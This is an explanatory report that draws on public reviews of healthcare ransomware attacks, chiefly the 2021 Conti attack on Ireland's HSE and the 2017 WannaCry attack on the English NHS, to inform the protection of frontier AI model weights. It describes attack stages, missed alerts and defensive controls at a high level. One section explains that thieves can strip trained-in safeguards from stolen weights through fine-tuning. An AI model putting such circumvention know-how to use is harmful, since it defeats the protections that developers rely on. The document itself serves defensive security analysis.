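# What reviews of healthcare cyberattacks teach about protecting frontier AI model weights

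## What are model weights, and why study attacks on hospitals to protect them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, uses these numbers in a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. During training, the developer's computers run huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The finished weights are stored in a set of files that holds nearly everything the developer paid for, and anyone with a copy of those files and suitable hardware can run the model.

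Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable of their time, therefore have good reason to guard their models' weights, and the leading American developers keep those of their best models private. Outsiders can't easily judge how well they do this, because the companies rarely publish details of their security or of attacks on it. Attacks on health organisations are better documented. Criminals have attacked them for years, often with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Several of those attacks led to long public reviews of what the intruders did and how the victims had failed to protect themselves, for example by keeping old systems, ignoring warnings and putting nobody in charge of security. The comparison with AI developers has limits, but an intruder who wants to copy a model has to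 do most of what a ransomware gang does, and these reviews describe those steps in a detail that is rare elsewhere.

### What a thief would get

Frontier models run to terabytes (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes), according to RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation. More exact sizes are available for models that anyone can download. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives its download size as 1.56 terabytes. The size depends on how many bytes are used to store each parameter. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters and takes up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each or about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte, according to 问舟 (2026), a reporter at the Chinese technology site IT之家. This compression usually makes a model slightly less accurate.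 Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the smaller file would take a little over three hours to copy and the larger one more than twelve.

The large size of the weights helps defenders somewhat. RAND's researchers point out that it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, whereas an engineer could memorise the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect).

Model weights attract thieves because they cost far more to make than to use. RAND's researchers cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief would still need to know the model's architecture, though the structure of the weights may reveal much of it. Running the model would also take powerful hardware. 问舟 notes that a single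 machine with a consumer graphics card has practically no chance of running Kimi K3.1 Pro. That rules out most hobbyists, but not a government or a criminal group that can rent servers.

A developer cannot usefully recover stolen weights, because the thief has a copy and can make more. Most of the evidence on this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the files deliberately. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that hosting sites can take such a model down, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can post them elsewhere. The developer also cannot correct those copies, as it can a model on its own servers. The same limits would apply to a stolen copy, and the developer might not know that it exists. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, observed that a skilled intruder can copy the weights and leave without altering the original file.

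A thief can also get around most of the developer's safeguards. Some, such as systems that monitor customers' requests for signs of misuse, are separate from the model and do nothing when the thief runs it on other machines. Others, such as refusing to help with weapons, are trained into the model, but a thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, says in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that once someone has the weights there is "almost nothing to stop an actor" from abusing the model.

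Researchers have repeatedly stripped the safeguards from open-weight models in this way, which is close to a direct test of what a thief could do. These experiments may even understate the problem, because a company that plans to publish its weights can prepare, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and has less reason to do so for a model it plans to keep private.

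The case for protecting weights is somewhat weaker for models whose abilities aren't dangerous in themselves, because a stolen model may soon be out of date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best private ones by less than a year. If so, something nearly as good as the stolen model will soon be free to download. Luisa Rodriguez put a version of this objection to Nevo, who answered that it depends on the worry. In a race between countries, a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear, though it might still give the thief years of advantage. If the worry is that someone will use a particular model to do something terrible, the release of a better one a few months later doesn't remove the danger. That seems right for any model whose abilities are dangerous in themselves.

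RAND's researchers counted one clear leak of a leading model and a second that is debatable, citing press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of intruders stealing a model, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model can be copied without anyone noticing.

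### How an attack unfolds

Ransomware attacks vary, but most pass through similar stages. Errol Weiss, security chief of Health-ISAC, which health organisations use to share information about threats, lists most of these stages in the Journal of AHIMA.

According to *Hacked to Pieces?* by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, attackers usually first get into a hospital's systems through phishing, where an employee clicks a link in an email that seems to come from someone trustworthy, or through known flaws in common software. Hospitals are prone to both because staff exchange a lot of email and because they run many legacy systems, meaning old hardware or software whose maker has stopped issuing security updates or whose owner has stopped installing them. More capable attackers may use a zero-day, a flaw they can exploit before the software's maker has a fix.

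Next the intruder secures a foothold, usually by installing a backdoor, a hidden way back in that still works after a restart or a password change. The first machine seldom holds anything valuable, so the intruder then looks for credentials, meaning passwords and other proofs of identity. The goal is a privileged account, one with administrator powers over other systems.

Once an intruder has credentials, they move from the first machine to others on the network until they reach something worth taking. Security specialists call this lateral movement. The intruder then copies data out of the network, a step called exfiltration, and finally encrypts the victim's files and demands payment for the key. Gangs that have copied the data also threaten to publish it. The *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), calls this "double extortion".

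Someone stealing weights from outside would go through the same stages from entry to exfiltration, but would stop before encryption. (An employee who can already read the files might start at the copying.) Encryption is usually how a hospital finds out about an attack. McGlave and colleagues' database dates each attack from its discovery, which was typically the day the files were encrypted or the systems went down and the ransom demand arrived. A weight thief has no reason to reveal the theft, so the dwell time, the interval between entry and discovery, could be far longer.

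Espionage cases give an idea of how long intruders can go undetected. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, intruders planted a backdoor in an update to widely used network software. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that about 18,000 organisations installed the update, and that the attackers, probably a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, singled out more than 200 of them. The attackers copied emails and documents, encrypted nothing for ransom, and went undetected for about 14 months.

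Defenders have a control for each stage. The table lists the controls that come up most often in the reviews and in proposals for protecting weights.

| Control | What it does | Where it interrupts the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Installs the maker's fixes for known flaws | Entry, lateral movement |
| Multi-factor authentication (MFA) | Requires a second proof at login, such as a hardware key, besides the password | Entry, use of stolen credentials |
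| Endpoint detection and response (EDR) | Monitors individual computers for suspicious behaviour and can block it | Foothold, credential theft, lateral movement |
| Network segmentation | Divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest | Lateral movement |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second person to agree before anyone gets access to something sensitive | Use of stolen credentials, misuse by insiders |
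| Egress limit | Caps how fast data can leave a protected environment | Exfiltration |
| Offline backups | Let the victim restore its files without paying | Encryption |

Only the control in the last row is useless against someone who wants to copy the weights. RAND grades fuller sets of controls at five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

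### What the attacks cost patients

The best evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. The paper links a database of American ransomware attacks to billing records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier draft counted 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

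The study compared patients who were in hospital when an attack was discovered with patients whom the same hospital had admitted and discharged in the five weeks before. Patients in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home, so the study made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack. The estimated effect of an attack is how much larger the gap between the two groups was at the attacked hospitals.

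In the published appendix by Neprash and colleagues, that effect is 1.27 percentage points compared with similar hospitals in the same state, and 1.40 points compared with hospitals attacked later. The average death rate was about 3.7 percent, so the risk of dying in hospital rose by 34 to 38 percent, or roughly one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients caught in an attack. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because the standard errors are wide and the estimate depends on the comparison group. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.3 points, and the draft by McGlave and colleagues, which used a broader group of hospitals in the same state, gave 0.77 points.

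Patient volume at attacked hospitals also fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026). *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found a smaller drop in England after the WannaCry ransomware spread through the health service in 2017. Infected hospitals had about 6 percent fewer admissions a day, and activity across the service as a whole did not change significantly.

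It is less clear whether attacks harm patients at neighbouring hospitals. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among these patients. But *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, cites a study of cardiac arrests near an attacked hospital, in which survival with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. A study of one condition near one hospital is weak evidence for a general claim, but both results could hold if the harm falls mainly on patients who need treatment within minutes.

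Almost all of this harm comes from losing the use of computers, which happens at the encryption stage. Exfiltration causes a different kind of damage. Attacks on American health organisations exposed the personal health information of 42 million patients between 2016 and 2021, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. For an AI developer, by contrast, nearly all the damage would come from the attacker having a copy of the weights. The death figures therefore don't indicate how bad a theft of weights would be, but they help explain why governments have looked so closely at how intruders got into hospitals.

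### Who writes the reviews

Not every attacked hospital discloses what happened. Michigan Public (2023) reported that victims of major ransomware attacks are still extremely reluctant to come forward. Researchers in San Diego did not name the attacked hospital in their study, *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. American law requires health organisations to report breaches of patient data, and the government lists them publicly, but the listings explain little about what happened. Most full accounts come from publicly funded health services or concern attacks so large that a legislature or regulator stepped in. Technology companies face less of this pressure to explain attacks, and in Nevo's experience private companies often try to play down what they lost.

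These accounts come from people with different powers and interests. National auditors, such as Britain's National Audit Office, examine how public bodies managed their money and risks, and report to parliament. A public inquiry is a panel that a government appoints, usually with the power to summon witnesses. Singapore convened one after intruders copied patient records from its SingHealth hospital group in 2018. When regulators fine an organisation for breaking the law, such as data protection law, they write a penalty decision that must set out the facts behind the fine. Sworn testimony comes from executives, who know a great deal but also have a company to defend. The chief executive of UnitedHealth, for example, testified to the US Congress in 2024 about the attack on Change Healthcare, its payments subsidiary.

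Finally, consultancies write reports for the victim organisation, which pays them and gives them access to its staff and records. The accountancy firm PwC wrote one for Ireland's Health Service Executive after criminals encrypted its systems in 2021, and the health service published it.

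## What went wrong in the Irish health service in 2021?

The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides Ireland's public health services. In 2021 it had 54 acute hospitals, more than 70,000 computers and other devices, and about 130,000 staff, including those at organisations it funds. Early on 14 May that year, criminals used Conti ransomware to encrypt a large part of its computer systems. The HSE switched off all its systems to contain the damage and took more than four months to restore nearly all of them.

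The fullest account is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a 157-page review that the HSE's board commissioned the month after the attack. PwC spoke to more than 190 people and analysed over 2,500 documents and other records. For the intruders' movements, it relied on a security firm that the HSE had hired. It did not recheck that firm's evidence or do its own forensic work. The published version omits some technical details and identifies hospitals only by letter. *Financial impact of cyber security attack*, a chapter of the report on the 2021 public accounts by the Irish state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, supplies a few names and identifies the security firm as Mandiant.

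### From the phishing email to the encryption

On 16 March 2021 someone at the HSE received a phishing email with an Excel file attached. The same person had received four emails with the same subject line between December and February, but none had infected the computer. On 18 March the recipient opened the attachment, which installed malicious software, and on 23 March the intruders set up a backdoor on the computer. Mandiant concluded that one group had broken in and a second had carried out the rest of the attack. According to PwC this is common, because some criminals specialise in gaining access and others in extortion.

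The first clear warning came on 31 March, when antivirus software on the infected computer detected two tools, Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for simulating attacks, which criminals use to control other people's computers. Mimikatz extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory. Ransomware groups commonly use both, and neither belongs on an ordinary office computer. But the HSE had set the software to monitor mode, so it recorded the commands without blocking them, and nobody started an investigation.

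Mandiant found no significant activity in the next five weeks. The first group may have spent that time handing over to the second, though PwC does not say so.

On 7 May the intruders installed more malicious software on the same computer, explored the network, used privileged accounts for the first time and broke into HSE servers. The antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six servers that day and on several more over the following days. The HSE did not notice these alerts until its security contractor pointed them out on 12 May.

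Meanwhile, the intruders had entered seven hospitals by 12 May, mostly through existing connections between the HSE's network and the hospitals' own. At Hospitals A and B, they exploited a well-publicised flaw that had a severity score of ten out of ten and an available patch.

On 10 May, staff at Hospital C noticed that its antivirus software had detected Cobalt Strike on two systems. They also suspected malicious activity on a domain controller, a server that checks logins for a whole network. They asked the hospital's security contractor whether they should worry. The contractor replied that the antivirus software had dealt with the threat and that "the risk is low here". In fact, the software had failed to quarantine the malicious files. Hospital C accepted the contractor's assessment and did not investigate further.

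On 12 May the HSE's contractor emailed its security operations team about alerts on two servers and asked for a full scan of them. The team ran the scans the same day. Late that evening Hospital A sent a more specific warning. It had found intruders on its own network, said the activity seemed to come from the HSE, and asked whether the HSE recognised two network addresses. On 13 May the HSE established that both addresses belonged to its own servers. This suggested that the threat came from the HSE, but in an internal email at 12:47 staff wrongly described Hospital A as the source. PwC describes the investigation behind this email as centred on IT and does not explain how it reached the wrong conclusion. Nobody connected Hospital A's report with the antivirus alerts.

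The contractor wrote again on 13 May to report threats on at least 16 systems, going back to 7 May, that the antivirus software had detected but not dealt with. The security operations team responded by asking the server team to restart servers. Restarting a server can help antivirus software finish removing a file, but it does not remove an intruder who holds administrator passwords. The HSE did not use its existing contract for emergency incident response or ask the government's National Cyber Security Centre for help.

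At about 01:00 on 14 May the intruders ran the ransomware at the HSE and six of the seven hospitals. The HSE's service desk received the first reports of failing systems at 02:50, and staff found encrypted servers in the data centre at 04:36. On a call that began at 05:10, they decided to cut all of the National Healthcare Network's connections. The network links the HSE with the hospitals.

### Two organisations that acted on their alerts

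The intruders also got into the Department of Health, the ministry responsible for the HSE. Neither the Department nor Hospital A (Beaumont Hospital in Dublin, according to a timeline from the Comptroller and Auditor General) suffered widespread encryption. PwC's account and the timeline allow both to be compared with two organisations that fared worse.

| Organisation | Intruders' first known access | First alert | Response before 14 May | Result |
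|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | 18 March | 31 March | Scanned two servers, requested restarts | Widespread encryption |
| Hospital C | 10 May | 10 May | Asked its contractor, did not investigate | Encryption |
| Hospital A | 11 May | 11 May | Brought in incident responders, reset passwords, changed firewall settings | No encryption reported |
| Department of Health | 11 May | 13 May | Brought in incident responders, installed EDR | Ransomware blocked on most systems |

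Hospital A called in specialist responders on 12 May. With their help, it contained the intruders using security software it already had, and it reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts. On 13 May the Department's monitoring contractor, Sophos, warned that it had found two pieces of malicious software. The same day the Department contacted the National Cyber Security Centre and hired the consultancy Grant Thornton, which helped it install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. When the intruders tried to run the ransomware the next day, EDR blocked it on the vast majority of the Department's systems, including its critical servers.

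The intruders got into nine organisations: the HSE, the seven hospitals and the Department. The two that brought in incident responders before 14 May avoided the worst damage, while Mandiant found encrypted files at the other seven. PwC thinks that the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded as those two did. This is the closest the review comes to having a comparison group, and it is a fairly good one for a single attack, because all nine faced the same criminals in the same week and their networks were connected.

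Hospital A and the Department were no better at keeping the intruders out, and Hospital A had left the ten-out-of-ten flaw unpatched. The difference was that they treated an alert as a possible break-in and got expert help within about a day. The Department provides stronger evidence that this helped, because the intruders tried to run the ransomware there and failed. At Hospital A, it is less clear whether the response blocked an attempt or the intruders never made one.

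Organisations that respond well to alerts may also have better staff or simpler networks, and either could explain part of the difference. Both organisations were much smaller than the HSE, which had no complete list of its own equipment. The intruders reached them only on 11 May, four days after first breaking into the HSE's servers, so they had less time to establish themselves. Each organisation also took several steps at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of EDR from that of outside expertise or new passwords. The attack on the Department was outside PwC's remit, and some of what PwC reports about the Department comes from an interview with the National Cyber Security Centre.

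Hospitals A and B would make a closer match, because the intruders exploited the same flaw at both and the first signs of intrusion appeared one day apart. However, PwC is inconsistent about Hospital B. It lists the hospital among those with encrypted files, but reports elsewhere that an outside firm confirmed the ransomware had not affected it.

Hospital A's emails arrived shortly before midnight on 12 May, which left the HSE about 25 hours to act. Installing EDR on 70,000 devices in a day would have been very hard. The HSE could have disconnected its network, a decision it later made just over two hours after the first reports of failure. But disconnecting it stopped hospitals from working normally, and on 13 May managers would have had to do that based on a suspicion. Responding to the alerts of 31 March or 7 May would have been much easier, with one computer or six servers to examine.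 The comparison therefore best supports PwC's conclusion for a response that began before the last day.

### Why the alerts went nowhere

The alerts eventually reached the HSE's security staff. According to PwC, the staff lacked the expertise to understand the alerts and had no set procedure for investigating or escalating them. The HSE had the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff in security roles, roughly one for every 4,700 devices. They included two students, and most had a background in general IT. One employee told PwC that "security is not in my job description but I do it part time". At the time, the senior specialist was checking the security of the Covid-19 vaccination system instead of doing their normal job.

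The Comptroller and Auditor General found that a contractor monitored the antivirus software only from 8am to 6pm, with someone on call outside those hours.

The HSE had no chief information security officer, the executive who normally answers for an organisation's security, and no other manager had overall responsibility for security. PwC calls this highly unusual for an organisation of the HSE's size and complexity. The chief information officer, who ran IT as a whole, had been an interim appointment since the end of 2018 and had little practical authority over the other organisations on the network. A project board for information security stopped operating in 2013. An advisory group on security disbanded some time before August 2019, and the HSE did not replace it. Staff who found a weakness therefore had nowhere obvious to report it, and one interviewee described asking for new security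 tools or changes as a "war of attrition".

#### The network and the old systems

PwC compared the HSE's defences with the 28 controls it considers most effective against ransomware gangs, and found serious gaps in 25 of them. Of these gaps, the lack of network segmentation probably did most to spread the damage. The National Healthcare Network was largely "flat", so an intruder in one part could reach most of the others. The HSE had also set up trust relationships with other organisations, which let users logged in to one network use services on another without logging in again. Nobody had mapped which administrators could reach which systems. The intruders gained control of 180 systems and 33 highly privileged accounts.

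This design was meant to give clinical staff easy access to the applications they needed. PwC accepts that security can conflict with ease of access, and notes that adding multi-factor authentication, for example, would change how staff work. Many of the hospitals on the network are also independent bodies that receive state funds, known in Ireland as voluntary hospitals. The HSE shared their risks but could not require them to adopt particular security controls.

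The HSE still had more than 30,000 computers running Windows 7, although Microsoft had stopped regular support for it in January 2020. One reason was the national medical imaging system, which hospitals use to store and share X-rays and other scans. The manufacturer supported it on newer versions of Windows only with an upgrade, which the HSE had not rolled out. Some hospitals, including Hospital A, had found their own way to run it on Windows 10. Internal auditors reported in 2018 that some of the imaging system's servers ran Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in July 2015.

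It isn't clear how much these legacy systems contributed to the attack, although they are among its best-known details. PwC blames the frailty of the HSE's IT in general, but does not trace any step in its main timeline to Windows 7. The intruders got in through an email attachment and moved around using administrator accounts, network connections and, at two hospitals, a flaw for which a patch existed. A modern operating system would have made some of this harder, but it wouldn't have fixed the flat network or the unread alerts.

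Nobody had updated the antivirus software's signatures, the descriptions it uses to recognise known malicious software, on the first infected computer for more than a year. That may be why it did not stop the infection on 18 March. But the software on that computer did detect Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz on 31 March, despite the outdated signatures. By then, a different setting or someone reading the alerts would have mattered more than an update.

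#### What the board knew

The HSE's managers knew about its security problems before the attack. In the first quarter of 2019 they recorded cybersecurity as a "High" risk on the corporate risk register. At the time of the attack the register listed the likelihood as 75 percent and the impact as "Major". The HSE's IT security policy dated from 2013, and managers had last updated it in 2014.

A committee of the board discussed the risk with management in September 2020, and management then revised its plan for reducing it. Several actions in the new plan were not due until after the attack, and PwC found that the ones already completed had made no material difference. On 27 November 2020 the full board received a presentation on cybersecurity that covered the growing danger from ransomware and many of the HSE's known weaknesses, including accounts with more privileges than they needed. But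 nobody linked those weaknesses to an attack that could disable the whole service, and the risk rating did not change.

PwC concludes that management never fully conveyed to the board how serious the exposure was. The board had a correct label for the risk and a list of faults, but no explanation of what such an attack would do to the hospitals. A chief information security officer would normally have provided that explanation. The committee that reviewed the risk included two experienced IT leaders but no security specialist.

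The review leaves unclear how much of this was due to a lack of money. The HSE's IT budget for 2021 was €202 million, some of it for Covid-19, out of a total budget of nearly €22 billion. PwC's terms of reference excluded judging whether this was enough, but PwC says years of low investment in IT staff had limited what the HSE could do. About 350 people ran IT for the whole organisation, and the HSE had approved recruiting 300 more shortly before the attack.

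PwC's comparison with similar organisations suggests that the HSE's security was unusually weak. PwC rated the HSE at level 1, "initial", on a security maturity scale from 0 to 5, while similar organisations that PwC had reviewed scored between 2.6 and 2.95. The HSE's list of known but unfixed weaknesses is weaker evidence, because almost any large organisation has such a list and PwC was writing with knowledge of the outcome.

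### What the intruders copied

On 12 and 13 May the intruders looked through folders at the HSE and several hospitals, opened files, packed them into compressed archives and visited a file-sharing website. Exfiltration usually looks like this, but Mandiant found no conclusive evidence that any files had left the network. The HSE did not collect activity logs from its systems in one place. It had a server that gathered antivirus alerts, but the ransomware encrypted that server beyond recovery, so the HSE could not establish which alerts had reached its central console before the attack.

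The HSE knows that it lost data because the criminals posted samples in an online chat room and some of the data appeared on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach with special software. The Financial Times published redacted extracts and arranged for Mandiant to receive a copy of the data.

*Lessons Learned from the HSE Cyber Attack* (2022), a briefing from the American health department (HHS), puts the amount of stolen data at 700 gigabytes, including patients' health information, but does not show how the figure was calculated. If it is right, the intruders took about half as much data as the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro contains, and nobody at the HSE noticed it leaving. Sending 700 gigabytes over the two days when Mandiant saw them handling files would have required an average of about 32 megabits per second, which is slower than many home broadband lines.

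A fast response did not necessarily protect the data either. Mandiant found signs that intruders were packing files and trying to reach file-sharing sites at Hospital A on 12 May, the day the hospital called for help, and it lists Hospital A among the organisations whose information was exposed. The hospital's response prevented encryption but may have come too late to prevent copying. This matters for protecting model weights, because a thief who wanted only a copy would not have needed the remaining day and a half.

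The Comptroller and Auditor General compared the 57 days the HSE took to identify its breach with an average of 207 days across 550 organisations reviewed by IBM Security. The HSE's figure runs from the opening of the attachment to the night of the encryption, so it reflects when the criminals chose to act, not how well the HSE could detect them. Little in PwC's account suggests that the HSE would have discovered the breach if they had copied the files and left without encrypting anything. Hospital A had told the HSE before the encryption that something was wrong, and the HSE had drawn the wrong conclusion.

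The HSE was also slow to work out whose data the criminals had. In August 2022, 15 months after the attack, it had still not informed the patients and staff affected.

### Luck, recovery and cost

The attack could have been much worse. The intruders did not go after medical devices or set out to destroy data, and their ransomware, unlike WannaCry in 2017, did not spread by itself. The vaccination system ran in the cloud, separately from the rest of the HSE's IT, and was offline for only a few hours. The intruders also used well-known tools and made little effort to hide, and PwC believes that modern security monitoring would almost certainly have spotted them. Their methods set off alerts, but the HSE missed these chances to respond. More careful intruders would have set off fewer alerts.

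The biggest piece of luck came on 20 May, when the criminals posted a link to a free tool that would decrypt the files. They had demanded almost $20 million, and the HSE and the Irish government had announced on the day of the attack, six days earlier, that they would not pay. Mandiant confirmed that the tool worked and built a more stable version, which the HSE then used across its network.

The HSE had been trying to restore its systems from backups, but stopped once it had the decryption tool. The ransomware had encrypted some of the online backups, and staff had copied data to offline tape only occasionally. The available copies also dated from different times, so the restored systems would not have matched one another. PwC thinks it highly likely that without the tool, the HSE would have lost some data permanently and taken considerably longer to recover.

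Even so, hospitals struggled for a few months. On the first morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services, and radiotherapy stopped at five centres. Staff went back to pen and paper. One hospital could not tell who had an appointment unless patients brought their letters. A surgeon phoned a family doctor about a patient who was due for surgery but had already had the operation. Services that still relied on paper records arguably coped best. PwC could not measure the harm to patients, partly because many records were incomplete and partly because the pandemic was also disrupting care.

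HSE managers told PwC in an interview that the ransomware had encrypted 80 percent of the IT environment, a figure HHS repeats as fact. Mandiant counted over 2,800 encrypted servers and 3,500 encrypted workstations. It considered this a minimum because staff had restored or rebuilt some machines before it could examine them.

Recovery was slow at first because the HSE had never planned for losing all its systems at once. It had no complete register of its applications, so staff had to work out during the crisis what they had, who was responsible for it and which hospital services depended on it, in some cases by asking the suppliers. A few key people held much of the necessary knowledge and became bottlenecks. The Irish Defence Forces helped to organise the effort. The HSE had decrypted 47 percent of its servers after one month, 94 percent after two and all of them after three. By 21 September,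 130 days after the encryption, it had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

In 2021 the attack cost the HSE €37 million in day-to-day spending and €14 million in capital spending, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General. About a third of the total went on outside professional services. The true cost is higher, and nobody has worked it out. The figures leave out the voluntary hospitals, the hours HSE staff spent on recovery, the work of keeping paper records and later typing them into the restored systems, and the harm to patients whose care was delayed.

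The organisations that stopped the ransomware still had costs. Beaumont Hospital estimated its additional costs at €512,000, of which about €233,000 would recur every year. The Department of Health spent almost €648,000 on the immediate response and its aftermath, and another €305,000 on a temporary monitoring and response service. Both organisations are much smaller than the HSE, so these totals are weak evidence of how much a quick response saves. Early warning itself was inexpensive, as the monitoring service that the Department had put out to tender before the attack cost €61,000 for three years.

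The largest figure is for the security improvements PwC recommended. The HSE initially estimated that these would cost almost €657 million over seven years, or about €94 million a year, which is more than its whole operating budget for IT in 2021. Much of that money would pay for work the HSE needed with or without the attack, so adding it to the damage would be misleading. By June 2022, the HSE had fully carried out three of the improvements.

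## Did other attacks on health organisations expose the same failures?

The Irish attack hit one group of connected organisations, and its main review came from a consultancy that the HSE had hired. Official accounts of attacks on the English health service, a hospital group in Singapore, an American payments company and a British software supplier help to show how typical the HSE's failures were. Most of the failures recur, but the most damaging failure and the control that would have helped most differed from case to case.

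### WannaCry and the English NHS, 2017

WannaCry was ransomware that spread as a worm, copying itself from one computer to the next without anyone directing it. It used a flaw in Windows network file sharing. It struck on Friday 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017, revised April 2018). The National Health Service (NHS) was not a specific target. That evening a security researcher activated a kill switch. The worm tried to contact a web address, and it stopped locking computers once that address responded.

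Smart (2018), in *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack*, judged that the NHS had responded well to an unprecedented incident. William Smart was the chief information officer for health and social care in England, so he was reviewing a system he helped to run. The auditors judged the response less favourably.

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and community services. It locked 34 of them out of computers. The other 46 did not report an infection but lost services anyway. Some had switched off email and other systems as a precaution, and others depended on data from an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices and eight other organisations. The auditors first counted 81 trusts but corrected the figure after four disputed their classification. These figures are largely self-reported,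 and some of the 46 did have a few infected devices.

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, 59 days before the attack. NHS Digital, the national body for health IT, emailed trusts in March and late April to ask them to install it. Every infected organisation had computers that lacked the patch or ran a version of Windows too old to receive it. Smart writes that none of the 80 affected trusts had applied the patch, but this claim is probably too broad because the evidence in his footnote concerns only infected organisations.

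Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported at the time, and installing an available update would have prevented most of the infections. About 5 percent of the NHS's computers and equipment still used Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing patches, but replacing every old computer would have prevented only a minority of the infections. Patching also mostly takes organisation, without the years and great expense of replacing systems.

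Some trusts could not patch everything themselves. Windows XP was built into equipment such as MRI scanners, which the manufacturers maintained. NHS England and NHS Digital told the auditors that the manufacturers' support was often poor. Trusts could have isolated these machines from the rest of the network, though this would have meant more manual work. Both reviews also conclude that better-managed firewalls, which filter the traffic entering a network, would have protected even unpatched trusts. The auditors refer to firewalls facing the internet, while Smart refers to those facing N3, the broadband network that connected all NHS sites and helped the worm to spread.

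#### Warnings without checks

The warnings about the flaw were timely and correct, but nobody checked whether trusts had acted on them. The Department of Health had no formal way to find out, and NHS Digital could advise trusts but not instruct them. The national bodies could apparently have set up a check in March, because on the day of the attack they did so within hours, asking every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or dealt with an infection.

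Before the attack, NHS Digital already had reason to doubt that trusts were following its advice. It had carried out voluntary security inspections at 88 trusts, and none had passed. Trusts also tended to overestimate how ready they were. NHS Digital's own review later found that trusts with fairly mature security mostly followed its guidance while vulnerable trusts did not act, so this kind of advice is least useful to the organisations that most need it.

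The inspections are poor evidence of why particular trusts fell victim, though. WannaCry locked only 34 trusts out of their computers, so at least 54 of the 88 that failed an inspection avoided this. Luck explains some of this. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two NHS regions, and NHS England believes this is because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, before the kill switch stopped it. Unpatched trusts elsewhere may have been just as vulnerable.

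The auditors looked for other traits that set the infected trusts apart. They found no clear link with leadership quality, as rated by the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health providers in England. The commission had rated leadership as inadequate at 12 percent of infected trusts and 7 percent of other organisations, but the 12 percent was only four trusts, and the inspectors had not focused on cybersecurity. Size was a better predictor, as 23 of the 34 infected trusts employed more staff than the median trust. Some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows. A worm that spreads through file sharing also has more machines to infect on a large network.

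#### Why trusts did not patch

More than half of local NHS organisations told Smart's review that they had put off patching because they worried that downtime would disrupt clinical services. Installing an update usually means restarting a computer, and a hospital that never closes has no obvious time to do it. Patching disrupted the work of doctors and the care of patients immediately, while its benefit was uncertain. Smart recommended giving a board-level executive the authority to order regular maintenance when it conflicts with clinical services. The HSE faced a similar conflict between security and easy access for clinical staff.

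Earlier warnings had not changed much either. In July 2016 two official reviews warned the Department that cyberattacks could cut off access to patient records. It published its formal response a year later, two months after WannaCry. Northern Lincolnshire and Goole, a trust in the north of England, cancelled 2,800 appointments after a ransomware attack in October 2016, and WannaCry infected it seven months later.

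The first hours of the response were confused. The Department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it with local organisations. These organisations reported the attack to NHS England, NHS Digital or the police. NHS England declared a major incident at 4pm, but the national bodies did not decide until 6.45pm that it would lead the response. Many trusts had lost email or switched it off, so staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. NHS England estimated that the NHS had cancelled about 19,000 appointments.

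NHS Digital's analysis suggested that WannaCry was not meant to steal data, although it could not be certain. We can therefore learn little from the case about how to stop someone copying a file. But it is strong evidence that a security instruction achieves little unless someone checks compliance and has the authority to enforce it.

### SingHealth, Singapore, 2018

The attackers who breached SingHealth copied data but did not encrypt it. Between 27 June and 4 July 2018 they took the names, addresses, identity numbers and other personal details of almost 1.5 million patients, and the outpatient medication records of about 159,000 of them. They repeatedly looked up one patient, the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong.

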